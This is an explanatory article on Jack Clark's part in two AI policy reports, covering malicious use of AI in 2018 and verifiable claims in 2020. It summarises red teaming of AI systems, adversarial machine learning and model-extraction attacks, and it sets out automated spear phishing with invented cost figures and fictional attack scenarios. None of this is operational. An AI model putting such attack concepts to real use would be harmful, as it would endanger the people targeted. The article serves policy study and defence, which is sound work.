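# Jack Clark's two co-authored policy reports: The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence (2018) and Toward Trustworthy AI Development (2020)

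## Jack Clark and the making of the two reports

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, led policy work at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. While at OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, he co-authored two long reports on AI policy with Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and others. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is about how criminals, terrorists and states might use AI to harm people and how to prevent it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) is about how outsiders could check what AI developers claim about their own systems. Both reports grew out of workshops and have many authors, so it takes some work to establish how much Clark contributed to each.

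As a reporter, Clark covered supercomputers and neural networks for publications ranging from The Register to BusinessWeek, according to his speaker's biography for the Schwarzman Centre's *Unfinished Revolutions*, an Oxford event. In April 2018, two months after the first report came out, he was OpenAI's Strategy and Communications Director, though his focus was AI policy and strategy, according to the official biography that the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) published when he testified there. At the time he was also helping to run the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in the field, and had joined a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He had given a talk on AI and dual use for the same think tank in 2017, the year the first report was taking shape. The U.S. House of Representatives' record of a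 June 2019 science committee hearing lists him as Policy Director, but the older title still appears with Gradient Dissent's *Building trustworthy AI systems and combating potential malicious use* (2020), a podcast episode from the month of the second report.

Clark is now Head of Public Benefit at Anthropic. He took the job on 11 March 2026, when the company launched the Anthropic Institute under his leadership to research the social effects of powerful AI, as Ekpotu (2026) reported in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. Anthropic placed three existing research teams in the institute and put Sarah Heck in charge of public policy. Clark still held the post in September 2026, when Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) covered his views for NPR in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*.

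### Dual use and red teaming

Both reports rely on two terms from older fields, one of which is "dual use." A technology is dual-use if the same knowledge or system can serve both beneficial and harmful ends or, in a narrower sense, both peaceful and military ones. In the 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues give chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology as examples. People in those fields have developed norms, such as reviewing a paper for danger before publication, and governments have added laws, such as export controls.

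The authors were wary of controlling AI the way governments had tried to control cryptography. Governments had run into difficulties when they used the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, for that purpose. AI resembles cryptography in several ways: it consists of algorithms, runs on general-purpose hardware, has a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. Regulators might therefore apply the same controls to AI by default.

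Red teaming, a common practice in the military and computer security, is a planned attempt to find flaws in a system or organisation by thinking and acting as an attacker would. A "red team" of security experts or staff attacks the organisation's own systems, within limits that prevent lasting damage, and sometimes a "blue team" responds. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called for such exercises because many of the attacks it warned of were still hypothetical, and a staged attack would show how much skill a real one takes and how well the defences work. The report named two areas as especially suitable: hacking with the help of AI, and adversarial machine learning, in which an attacker feeds an AI system inputs or training data that make it go wrong. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) added that a developer can also attack its own systems to show outsiders that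 it has paid attention to misuse.

### The Oxford workshop and the 2018 report

The first report began with a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, chaired it. Brundage and colleagues name 36 participants, among them specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Clark and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were the two participants from OpenAI.

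The first day opened with background talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, with an emphasis on risks that few people had explored. In the afternoon the participants broke into groups to discuss possible attacks and then defences. A smaller group met on the second day. They agreed that someone should produce a research agenda, and they voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable to focus the writing that followed.

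The report's appendices record a little of the discussion. Many participants doubted that anyone could formally verify modern AI systems, meaning prove mathematically that they behave as intended. The group also considered chips that would stop anyone copying a trained AI model without first deleting the original. There is no record of who proposed or doubted what, because the organisers held the workshop under Chatham House rules, which allow participants to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it.

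Brundage and Avin led the drafting, working from workshop notes and further research, and circulated the draft to all the attendees and additional experts. The finished report has 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to Cussins (2018) in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*. Sixteen of the 26 are also listed as workshop participants. The authors note that not all the participants necessarily endorse all the findings.

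The order of names is the best evidence of Clark's part. The title page lists the authors "in order of contribution", with Clark third, directly behind the two chairs, and Amodei last. Someone who had only attended the workshop and commented on a draft would be unlikely to be listed ahead of 23 other people, so it is fair to call Clark a major contributor and the leading one from OpenAI. But the order doesn't show which pages he wrote, and the authors name only Brundage and Avin as drafters, followed by "et al.", in their account of the writing.

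On 20 February 2018, the day Brundage and colleagues posted the report, OpenAI published *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), an announcement by Clark, Michael Page and Amodei, the report's three OpenAI-affiliated authors. They described the report as the outcome of almost a year of sustained work and grouped its advice under three headings.

The first was to acknowledge that AI is dual use. Researchers should examine their own projects for ways malicious actors could misuse them. Possible remedies included assessing what harm a result could enable before deciding how much of it to publish, and sharing some safety-related work only among a small set of trusted organisations. The other two headings were learning from cybersecurity practices, such as red teaming, and bringing more kinds of people into the discussion. Selective publication was a striking recommendation from OpenAI, whose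 name suggests openness. The three wrote that OpenAI had spent two years working out its internal policies and would now start to engage a wider audience.

Six days later, Clark wrote about the report in Import AI, his weekly newsletter on AI research, which then had more than ten thousand readers and now has more than 100,000. In *Import AI #83*, Clark (2018) described it as something that "a bunch of people (including me)" had spent the last year on. He argued that people have misused nearly every significant technology, but that AI is particularly dangerous because it runs on generic hardware, most of it is open-source software, and advances in its capabilities happen in public. He thought the habit of releasing everything was "somewhat acceptable today but probably unacceptable in the future".

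In his newsletter, Clark was more dismissive of regulation than his co-authors. He wrote that AI was more than dual use; it was "omni-use", and so trying to regulate it in a way that stops bad people from doing bad things was "(mostly) a non-starter". He preferred new forms of governance, norms within the research community and standards for sharing information. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists legislative and regulatory responses among the subjects for further research, so the newsletter is a better guide to Clark's own opinion in 2018.

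The next item in the same issue gave an example. The Chinese company Baidu had trained a system to clone a person's voice from recorded samples. Clark thought it could help services that must handle many accents, but could also damage trust in recorded speech. At the time, the best results needed a hundred samples and still sounded "like a troll speaking from the bottom of a well", but he expected real problems once developers had more computing power.

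He also argued for norms in Congress. On 18 April 2018 Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a House subcommittee on information technology that he would concentrate on ethics, the workforce, and measuring and forecasting AI. Malicious use was not one of his main headings. At the hearing, however, he called for "a broad set of ethical norms" because he believed that "existing regulatory tools are and will be insufficient", FedScoop reported.

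He also recommended that government agencies set up competitions modeled on the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge (Route Fifty, 2018). This was a contest between automated hacking systems, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Brundage and colleagues use the same contest in the report to explain the red-team exercises they have in mind. Clark may have contributed to that passage, but the contest was well known in computer security, and any of several co-authors could have suggested it.

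### The San Francisco workshop and the 2020 report

Brundage had moved to OpenAI by the time of the second report. Work on it began in earnest with a workshop on trust in AI development generally, held in San Francisco in April 2019. Brundage and colleagues list 35 attendees, including Clark, from universities, industry laboratories and civil society. The organisers had set out several dimensions of trust in a white paper beforehand and invited experts in each. One dimension was third-party auditing, in which an independent body examines a developer's conduct or systems.

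The authors acknowledged that fewer than a third of the participants were women and that people of colour were under-represented. They also wished for more people from low-income communities and people with disabilities, and for more geographic, political and religious variety.

Brundage, Avin, Jasmine Wang, Haydn Belfield and Gretchen Krueger led the writing. Some of the workshop attendees joined them, and after a first round the team looked for new authors with expertise the workshop had lacked. Specialists drafted the subsections on subjects they knew, and the drafts changed substantially in response to comments. External reviewers checked parts of the report, but the report as a whole did not go through formal peer review. Partly in response to the reviewers, the authors kept narrowing the scope to avoid overreach, and they settled on verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough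 for evidence and argument to bear on whether they are true.

Toward Trustworthy AI Development has 59 authors and 30 affiliations on its title page. Ten authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. Ten people, including Clark, co-wrote both reports. Only 14 of the 35 people at the workshop became authors, so about three-quarters of the authors had not attended it.

Clark is listed much lower this time, in 24th place. The five corresponding authors contributed equally and come first, and the others follow "roughly in order of contribution". Contributions could be writing, research or review for one or more sections, and some authors also supplied content through the workshop or later discussions. For everyone but the first five, authorship does not imply endorsement of everything in the report. The authors concede that with so many people it was hard to ensure that everyone fully supported all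 the content.

A sentence from the 2020 report is thus weak evidence of what Clark thought. An appendix on arms control uses the word "omni-use", which he had promoted two years earlier, but this does not establish that he drafted the passage. Several of his specialist co-authors could have taken the word from him or from someone else.

Clark gave his view of the main idea in the Weights & Biases podcast released on 22 April 2020. In the transcript, *Jack Clark — Building Trustworthy AI Systems*, he compares a company's ethical principles to a politician's campaign promises, which listeners have to take on trust because the speaker can offer little proof.

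He then gave the example of a developer that claims to have dealt with the main biases in its system. The developer could offer a bounty to anyone who finds a bias it has missed. If the system will make decisions about people's finances, the developer could also submit it to a third-party audit. Outsiders would then rely on the results of the bounty and the audit rather than the developer's word.

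The host objected that he used all kinds of technology without anyone verifying claims about it. Clark agreed that expecting everyone to verify everything would be absurd. He wanted the tools for a few critical situations. He thought AI needed them more than most technology because nobody can fully list in advance what a large neural network will do.

Clark could point to work OpenAI was already doing on two of the recommendations. One was for developers to share their red-teaming methods. He said companies cannot tell each other much about proprietary products but can compare techniques, and that OpenAI had been emailing people at other companies its methods for probing a model for bias. They could say whether the probes looked sensible without discussing their own models.

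The other was public funding of computing power for academics, who cannot check industry's claims if they cannot afford experiments of the same size. Clark wanted governments to give researchers credits to spend with any of five or six large cloud providers. Governments that had paid for supercomputers were keen to use those instead, but he thought supercomputers were mostly the wrong tool, since most researchers would be content with a server with eight graphics processors. He said he and his colleagues were "kind of lobbying" governments for such a scheme. In the interview, this recommendation is tied more closely to his own policy work than any other in the 2020 report.

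He also expected the participating organisations and some others to try several of the mechanisms over the next year or two. OpenAI made a similar but looser commitment in its announcement of the report, saying it would look to adopt several of them in the future.

Clark also discussed malicious use in the conversation, and had changed his mind on some points since 2018. OpenAI had initially withheld GPT-2, a text-generating model it announced in 2019, partly for fear of misuse. Clark now called this "a classic error" because he and his colleagues had been worrying about later versions of the technology instead of the one they had. There had turned out to be relatively little misuse. He reasoned that putting such a model to bad use was probably as hard as putting it to good use, and that most people wanted the good uses. He would still release a model in stages, but he would study its biases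 and potential for abuse earlier.

Clark's longer-term view was still the one he had given in the newsletter. He was confident that researchers could not keep putting everything online at once. He predicted that by 2025 AI services would be so capable that cloud companies and governments would have to work out together which ones everyone could use and which needed more control.

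## The 2018 report on the malicious use of AI

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage and colleagues considered only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. They concentrated on machine learning, in which a system improves at a task through experience. They included only deliberate harm, where someone uses an AI system, or tampers with somebody else's, to undermine the security of a person, an organisation or a group.

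*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* did not cover accidents, biased algorithms, indirect effects such as mass unemployment, or dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as a race between developers who skimp on safety to get ahead. The report called these threats important but said that nobody had yet studied the malicious use of AI as a whole.

### From six properties to three changes

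The argument starts from six properties of AI, one of which is dual use. A drone that delivers packages can be similar to one that delivers explosives, and a program that looks for flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders. Researchers therefore can't always avoid harm by choosing harmless projects.

AI systems are also often efficient and scalable. Once trained, they can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and their owner can do much more of it by adding computing power or making copies. A police force with one face-recognition system can run it on many camera feeds for far less than it would cost to pay human analysts. By 2018, AI already exceeded the best humans at some tasks, such as chess and Go. The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence sees no reason in principle why human ability should be the limit in other tasks.

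The other three properties are about who can attack and how. AI can give its user anonymity and psychological distance. An assassin who sends an autonomous weapon, for example, doesn't have to be at the scene or look at the victim. Advances spread rapidly because researchers publish their papers and often their code, and others reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. Finally, AI systems have weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix, such as those that adversarial machine learning exploits. An attacker might alter a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign to make a self-driving car mistake it for something else.

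Brundage and colleagues expected these properties to lead to three changes unless defences improved. First, existing threats would expand. Cheap systems that spread quickly let more people carry out attacks, and scalable ones let those people attack more often and choose victims who were not worth the trouble before. Anonymity and distance might also make people more willing to attack, though the evidence for this is thin. They pointed out that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. This shows that watching is hard to bear, but not how many more people would kill if they didn't have to watch.

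Some new threats also arise because AI can do things no human can. Few people can imitate another person's voice convincingly, and no team could steer every drone in a large swarm by hand. Other threats arise because defenders use AI themselves. If many robots run the same system, one trick can make all of them fail at once.

Third, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* expects the typical attack to become more effective, better targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit the weaknesses of AI systems.

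### The spear-phishing example

Spear phishing is the clearest example of the first and third changes. In ordinary phishing, a criminal sends the same deceptive message to a huge number of people, hoping that a few will hand over a password or money. In spear phishing, the criminal researches the victim and writes a message that appears to come from someone like a colleague. Spear phishing works better but takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between reaching many people and being convincing.

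The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. The cost per victim is the cost of a message divided by its chance of success.

| Method | Cost per message | Success rate | Cost per victim | Victims for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by hand | $20 | 10% | $200 | 5 |
| Sent in bulk | $0.001 | 0.01% | $10 | 100 |
| Tailored automatically | $0.05 | 5% | $1 | 1,000 |

Without automation, tailoring a message to a victim pays only if the criminal expects to get more than $200 from them. A company's finance director may be worth the effort, but most people receive the bulk message, which succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

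In this example, automatically tailored messages succeed half as often as messages tailored by hand, but each costs 1/400 as much. Compared with bulk mail, each costs 50 times as much but succeeds 500 times as often. The attacker no longer has to give up scale to be effective, and anyone who might yield more than a dollar becomes a worthwhile target.

The result depends heavily on the success rate. If better filters and warier users cut it from 5% to 0.5%, an automatically tailored attack would cost $10 per victim, the same as bulk mail.

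The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence cited some evidence that tailored phishing could be automated. Researchers at ZeroFox, a security company, had built a system that wrote tweets tailored to a user's interests, and a high rate of users clicked on a link that could have been malicious. Russian hackers had sent tailored messages carrying malware to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, which probably took a lot of work. But Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They added that investigators might not be able to tell such an attack from one that used human labour or simple automation.

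### Scenarios

The report groups threats into those to digital, physical and political security, and illustrates each group with short fictional scenes. In one digital scene, large companies and some governments use AI to find flaws in their own software, and become safer. A year or two later, organised criminals adopt the same methods and release "WannaLaugh", ransomware they keep updating with new exploits. Tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data. The countermeasures stop the epidemic but ruin millions more devices.

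In the physical security scenario, an assassin buys a cleaning robot of the same brand that a German ministry uses. It follows the ministry's own robots in from the car park and cleans alongside them until it recognises the finance minister, then approaches her and explodes. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid cash, and have no further leads.

The attacker in the political scene is a government. A man angry about corruption writes long rants online and buys materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs. The next day a police officer comes for him at work, because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a threat. When he objects, the officer tells him he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy.

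*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that physical attacks would be harder to defend against than digital ones in the near term. A company like Google can protect many people with one spam filter. A drone can strike anywhere, while radar, lasers and nets are expensive and mostly guard places such as airports and military bases. The report also said that video authentication was still ahead of forgery in 2018, but expressed concern that this would change. Good forgeries would also help guilty people dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

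### Recommendations and the question of openness

Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations. The first was that policymakers work closely with technical researchers. The second was that researchers take dual use seriously and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm. The other two were to learn from fields such as computer security and to bring more kinds of people into the discussion. The last three recommendations match the headings of OpenAI's announcement.

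The advice to policymakers and researchers came from a worry at the workshop that policymakers who didn't understand the technology might write bad rules. Researchers who feared such rules, or damage to their field's reputation, might then avoid the subject and leave policymakers no better informed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also recommends that policymakers not impede research unless the benefits justify it.

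They proposed four areas for further research:

- learning from cybersecurity, for example through red teaming and confidential ways to report flaws in AI systems
- exploring different degrees of openness in publishing research
- promoting a culture of responsibility through education, ethical standards and perhaps protection for whistleblowers
- developing technical and policy solutions, such as privacy protection, shared AI defences, monitoring of hardware and other inputs, and changes to the law

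Openness was the most disputed of these. AI researchers commonly published their methods and code, which let others check and build on their work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged those benefits, but argued that publishing everything by default also gives malicious people better tools. They discussed three main ways to publish less.

Pre-publication risk assessment, which OpenAI's announcement also suggested, might apply only to areas of special concern, such as research on attacking AI systems. There is a precedent in computer security, where researchers who find a serious flaw keep it secret until the developer has had a chance to fix it. The comparison is limited because a delay helps when someone can write a patch in the meantime, but no patch can remove a computer's ability to imitate a voice. The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence itself asked whether such assessments were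 premature, since it was still hard to know which AI research mattered most for security.

With central access licensing, a provider keeps an AI system on its own servers and customers pay to use it there. Companies already sold image recognition this way in 2018. Many people can benefit from the system without getting a copy of it, and the provider has a chance to notice abuse. But *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* questions how long this could last as computing power and expertise become easier to obtain. It also lists an attack that would undermine this arrangement, in which someone sends a system many inputs and works out its inner parameters from the outputs.

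Selective sharing, which also appears in OpenAI's announcement, would limit some work to people and organisations that met certain criteria, such as good information security and adherence to ethical norms. For example, a tool that uses AI to break into computers could go to trusted organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws. The report does not settle who would decide which recipients to trust.

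None of these measures would permanently keep AI from capable attackers. Clark and his co-authors expected imperfect compliance and thought that determined, well-funded groups could steal code through espionage. They were more hopeful that the measures could reduce the risk from less capable attackers, if developers also made their systems more secure.

### Attack and defence

Clark and his co-authors disagreed on many points and declined to predict whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the longer run. They did expect malicious use of AI to grow along with ordinary use, as it had with electricity and computer networks.

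Clark and his co-authors were optimistic about problems with visible solutions that the people responsible have an interest in carrying out. A software company, for example, has good reason to use AI to find its own flaws before criminals do. But they thought people would be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking. Even cybersecurity experts fall for well-targeted emails. Peter Eckersley, a co-author from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told E-Commerce Times that people would need "individual and society-wide immune systems" against manipulative algorithms.

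The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence also predicted that protection would be uneven. It described the most catastrophic attacks, such as one on a facility for weapons of mass destruction, as the least likely, because governments and large companies have the most to lose and can pay for defences. Small businesses, poorer states and individuals would depend on the protections large technology companies built into their products, which would give those companies still more data and power. If attackers remained hard to identify and punish, according to the report, a steady run of small and medium-sized attacks could erode trust within societies and between governments.

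### Reception in 2018 and 2019

Press coverage was widespread and often alarmed. The alarm was already present in *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, a press release from the University of Cambridge, one of the authors' own institutions, which warned of rogue states, criminals and terrorists. Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* and BusinessWorld's *Security experts raise the alarm over ‘malicious use’ of AI tech* gave the same warning. SiliconANGLE's *It’s true, says new report* (2018) compared the future to *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology gone wrong. The report covered only technology plausible within five years, but Cambridge referred to the next decade and two of the outlets to the next five to ten years.

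The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which co-released the report, emphasised the benefits of AI as much as the risks. Another favourable account, by Cussins, appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which had helped fund the report.

The report's direct influence on parliaments is harder to establish. A co-author wrote in JUnQ, a science journal, that the team had since consulted several governments, companies and civil society groups on the recommendations, and that the report featured in *AI in the UK*, the House of Lords AI committee's report of April 2018. The passage on criminal misuse in *AI in the UK* does not cite *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, but the committee heard from the institutes behind the workshop. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave evidence on automated spear phishing. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of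 Intelligence in Cambridge suggested that about 1% of AI research, on applications with a high risk of misuse, should stay unpublished.

Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, preferred principles and guidelines to fixed rules. The committee recommended that universities and research councils refuse grants unless applicants showed how their work could be misused and what they would do to prevent it. This is a firmer demand than any Brundage and colleagues made of researchers, and it applies before the research begins. The peers also criticised the government for a draft cybersecurity strategy that mentioned the opportunities of AI but none of its risks.

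Brundage and colleagues were less careful with a poll taken at Black Hat, a security conference. They cite it as finding that 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year, but the House of Lords committee cited the same poll as finding that 62% believed hackers were already using machine learning.

OpenAI's own staff were the main people to raise these ideas in the US Congress. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, cited Clark's announcement of the report in a footnote to his testimony to the House Science Committee. In June 2019 Clark told the House intelligence committee that fake images, audio, video and text were becoming cheaper and easier to make and could be used to manipulate public opinion, which was close to the report's argument about political security. Lawmakers therefore heard the argument, but the testimony isn't evidence that they acted on it.

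### The critics and the authors' replies

Kenan Malik, a columnist for the Observer, wrote the fullest criticism of the report in *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which he also posted on his blog, Pandaemonium. He thought the report more sensible than warnings of human extinction, but saw it as part of a "techno panic". He argued that if a robot can carry a bomb up to a minister, a person can too, and that the real failure is that nobody checked for explosives. Terrorists had already been turning to simpler methods, such as driving cars into crowds.

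Malik was right about the explosives, but his objection does not address the end of the story, where the police have no suspect. A human bomber has to be at the scene, while the robot's owner can be anywhere. This is the anonymity that *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes. The Islamic State and Hamas had already carried out attacks with drones, which gives its scenario some support, though people piloted those drones.

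Malik responded to the concern about fake videos by noting that people had lived with Photoshop for decades and had learned to distrust pictures. He blamed fake news on social divisions and on people's willingness to believe whatever suits them. Brundage and colleagues conceded that propaganda doesn't need AI and that they did not know how far political bots had changed anyone's opinion. They worried that AI would make deception cheaper and easier to aim at the most susceptible people.

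Other critics found the report speculative. Vice pointed out that AI still had trouble telling a turtle from a gun. That was a fair warning against expecting too much of AI, but the report also counted such mistakes as a danger, because attackers can exploit them. The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence said that its scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might not be technically possible within five years. This caveat answers the charge of false prediction, but it makes the report harder to prove wrong. Readers are also likely to remember the vivid story about a murdered minister longer than the caveat before it.

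The report could also be criticized as vague. *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), an unsigned blog post, mocked its "dense text" and counted 38 pages on what could go wrong. The chapter on how to respond has eight pages, and many of its proposals are questions. Brundage and colleagues had anticipated this criticism, calling the report exploratory and saying they would rather identify subjects for research than make detailed proposals that might not work. That is reasonable for a first survey, but it gave a legislator who wanted to act in 2018 little to put into a bill.

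Malik's objection to secrecy was more serious. He feared that people would accept more state surveillance in exchange for safe AI, and would let a few individuals and institutions keep research findings to themselves. He asked whether this might itself be a dystopia. The danger is greatest with selective sharing and central access, because organisations that withhold a system for safety may also profit from being the only ones to have it.

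A footnote in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warns that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" to reduce openness more than necessary, for instance when the real motive is commercial competition. It says that anyone who adopts new limits on publication should explain the reasons publicly so that others can judge them. Its model is the open debate among biologists about experiments that make organisms more dangerous in order to study them. But a company can give a false reason, and the footnote offers outsiders no way to find out.

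## The 2020 report on verifiable claims

By 2020, more than 80 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles for AI. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage and colleagues pointed out that these principles were not binding, and that outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company followed its own. Engineers could also ignore them. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, once read engineers he worked with a principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They told him it would not affect how they worked, according to VentureBeat's *AI researchers propose bias bounties to put ethics principles into practice*.

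Toward Trustworthy AI Development compares AI with aviation. Passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions that keep aircraft safe, rather than an aircraft maker's publicity about safety, and AI had few such safeguards. The lack of evidence also affects developers, because a company that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners is under pressure to do the same.

The remedy was to make more claims verifiable, meaning falsifiable and open to evidence about how likely they are to be true. A company's promise to act in society's interests is too vague to test, but someone can check a promise to follow published data-handling rules by comparing the rules with records of what the company did.

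This standard is looser than formal verification, which requires mathematical proof. Methods for proving things about machine-learning systems were at an early stage, and no proof could settle whether a company keeps its promises. Brundage and colleagues instead borrowed a method from nuclear and aviation safety, where engineers set out a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects the two. If a carmaker claims that its self-driving car stops for pedestrians at night, the evidence might be test drives, and the argument would be that the test roads resemble the ones customers use. A sceptic can then challenge either the evidence or the argument.

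The report recommends ten mechanisms for producing such evidence: four concern institutions, three software and three hardware.

### Third-party audits

Developers often have good reasons for secrecy, since their files may contain trade secrets, personal data or a system that criminals could misuse. But secrecy also protects developers with something to hide. A third-party auditor can examine this material under secure conditions and tell outsiders whether the developer's claims are accurate. The auditor might check how thoroughly a company tested a medical system, whether a search engine has harmful biases, or where training data came from.

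Brundage and colleagues described four forms that auditing could take:

- an independent body audits developers, with government backing to police and punish them
- several agencies carry out the audit entirely within government
- a private expert organisation, or a group of them, does the work
- the developer audits itself and then publishes some or all of the results

The last of these is not a third-party audit by the report's definition, because the developer chooses both what to examine and what to publish.

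*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* left open who should pay for audits. The money could come from the developers being audited, large companies in the industry, or taxpayers. The choice matters because an auditor paid by the developer it audits has a reason to be lenient. Clark and his co-authors hoped that reputation would help, as it does in accounting, where firms prefer credible auditors. They also considered licensing auditors, but doubted that one licence could cover so many methods and uses of AI.

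Nobody had yet established good techniques for auditing AI systems, so *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended only that a coalition of developers, civil society groups, policymakers and others create a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits.

### Regulatory markets

One possible source of funding was a "regulatory market", for which the report cites a 2020 paper by Clark and Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto professor who was also affiliated with OpenAI. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* argued that governments were too slow and had too little money and technical expertise to keep up with AI, while self-regulation left companies in charge despite their conflict of interest.

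Under their alternative, the government would set the outcome and private regulators would choose the method. For self-driving cars, the government could set a maximum accident rate. It would license several regulators, either companies or non-profits, and require every carmaker to hire one. The regulator might collect data from the cars, use machine learning to detect risky driving, and fine carmakers that broke its rules. The government would track accidents among each regulator's clients and could suspend or revoke that regulator's licence.

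Carmakers could switch regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency. The regulators would not be supposed to compete on leniency, since all of them would have to achieve the outcomes the government set. Clark and Hadfield expected the profits to attract engineers and investors, and imagined OpenAI's safety and policy team becoming a start-up that sold regulation. A government might have to oversee only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

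Regulators might be lenient with the companies that pay them, and the paper examines two precedents at length. In the 1970s, American credit-rating agencies began charging the issuers of the bonds they rated. Financial rules relied on these ratings, but the government barely supervised the agencies, and in 2008 whole classes of top-rated securities were downgraded to junk almost overnight. In aviation, the US regulator let manufacturers' own employees do much of its safety work. Investigators found that one inspector responsible for nearly 400 of these employees had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, this lack of oversight was suspected of contributing.

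Clark and Hadfield concluded that private regulators work only under a government with the money and will to discipline them. They found a more hopeful example in medical devices, where five countries accept a single audit by an approved private organisation. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Manufacturers evidently liked the scheme, but it was too early to tell how well the audits worked.

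The market also needs enough customers. If only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, they cannot support several competing regulators. This is a serious limitation for the most advanced systems, which few companies can afford to develop.

The citation is the clearest sign of Clark's own thinking in the 2020 report. In his 2018 newsletter he had mostly dismissed regulation as a way to stop bad people from misusing AI. Here he wanted governments to make regulation compulsory for the companies that build and deploy it. The two positions are compatible, but the later one gives governments much more to do. But the idea may owe more to Hadfield, who had written about private suppliers of rules in 2017. She is also listed 18 places ahead of Clark among the report's authors, so she may well have contributed the passage.

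*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* gives the idea one paragraph and adds that private audits should complement government regulation rather than replace it. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) develops the idea further, arguing that competing regulators could draw on what people in the regulated industries know and notice risks beyond the few that are politically prominent.

### Red teams, bounties and incident reports

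Red teams look for flaws that a developer has not thought of, while audits test claims it has already made. Few AI developers had staff who knew how to think like an attacker, so Brundage and colleagues asked developers to run red-team exercises and share their tools and methods. A professional community of red teamers from different companies would also spread the cost, which would help small developers. The authors saw a risk that its members would all learn the same techniques and miss the same flaws.

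Cooperation between competitors can also break antitrust law, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition was unsafe. AI companies would therefore need clear limits on what their red teams could tell each other.

Outsiders also found flaws, but they had little reason to report them to the developer and no formal way to do so. The report recommended that developers try paying people who report bias and safety problems, as software companies pay "bug bounties" to people who report security holes. VentureBeat reported that Google said it had paid out $21 million in bug bounties. JB Rubinovitz, a co-author of the report, had proposed bounties for bias in 2018.

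Such a scheme is harder to run than a bug bounty, partly because a bias may have no ready fix, whereas a programmer can often repair a security hole. Brundage and colleagues thought a bounty could still be worth paying in some cases, because users benefit from an accurate description of a system's faults. The developer would have to decide how much to pay for each kind of flaw, and a badly designed bounty could draw people into the wrong work.

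The fourth institutional recommendation was for developers to share more information about AI incidents, meaning undesired or unexpected behaviour that causes or could cause harm. Companies prefer to publicise their successes, which gives the public and regulators a skewed picture of the risks. When a company discloses an incident, everyone else learns from it, but only that company suffers the embarrassment.

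A hypothetical example shows how strong this obstacle is. Suppose ten developers each have one incident to report. A developer that discloses loses 5 points in reputation, and each of the other nine gains 1 point. If all ten disclose, each gains 9 points and loses 5, for a net gain of 4. But a developer that keeps quiet while the others disclose gains 9 and loses nothing. Every developer therefore has the same incentive to keep quiet, and if they all do, none of them learns from the others' incidents.

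Brundage and colleagues mainly wanted to make disclosure less damaging to those who disclosed. A neutral organisation would collect reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names, and researchers would search a secure database of the reports for patterns. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, had begun a pilot database, but the volunteers and contractors working on it used public information.

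Anonymity reduces what a developer loses by disclosing an incident, but doesn't make disclosure advantageous. If it cut the loss in the example from 5 points to 1, each developer would still do better by keeping quiet. The authors hoped that public commitments to routine sharing would create a norm, and expected that experience with voluntary reports could guide governments if they later made reporting mandatory. They conceded that no one can tell from a record of shared incidents how many a company has left out.

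### Software

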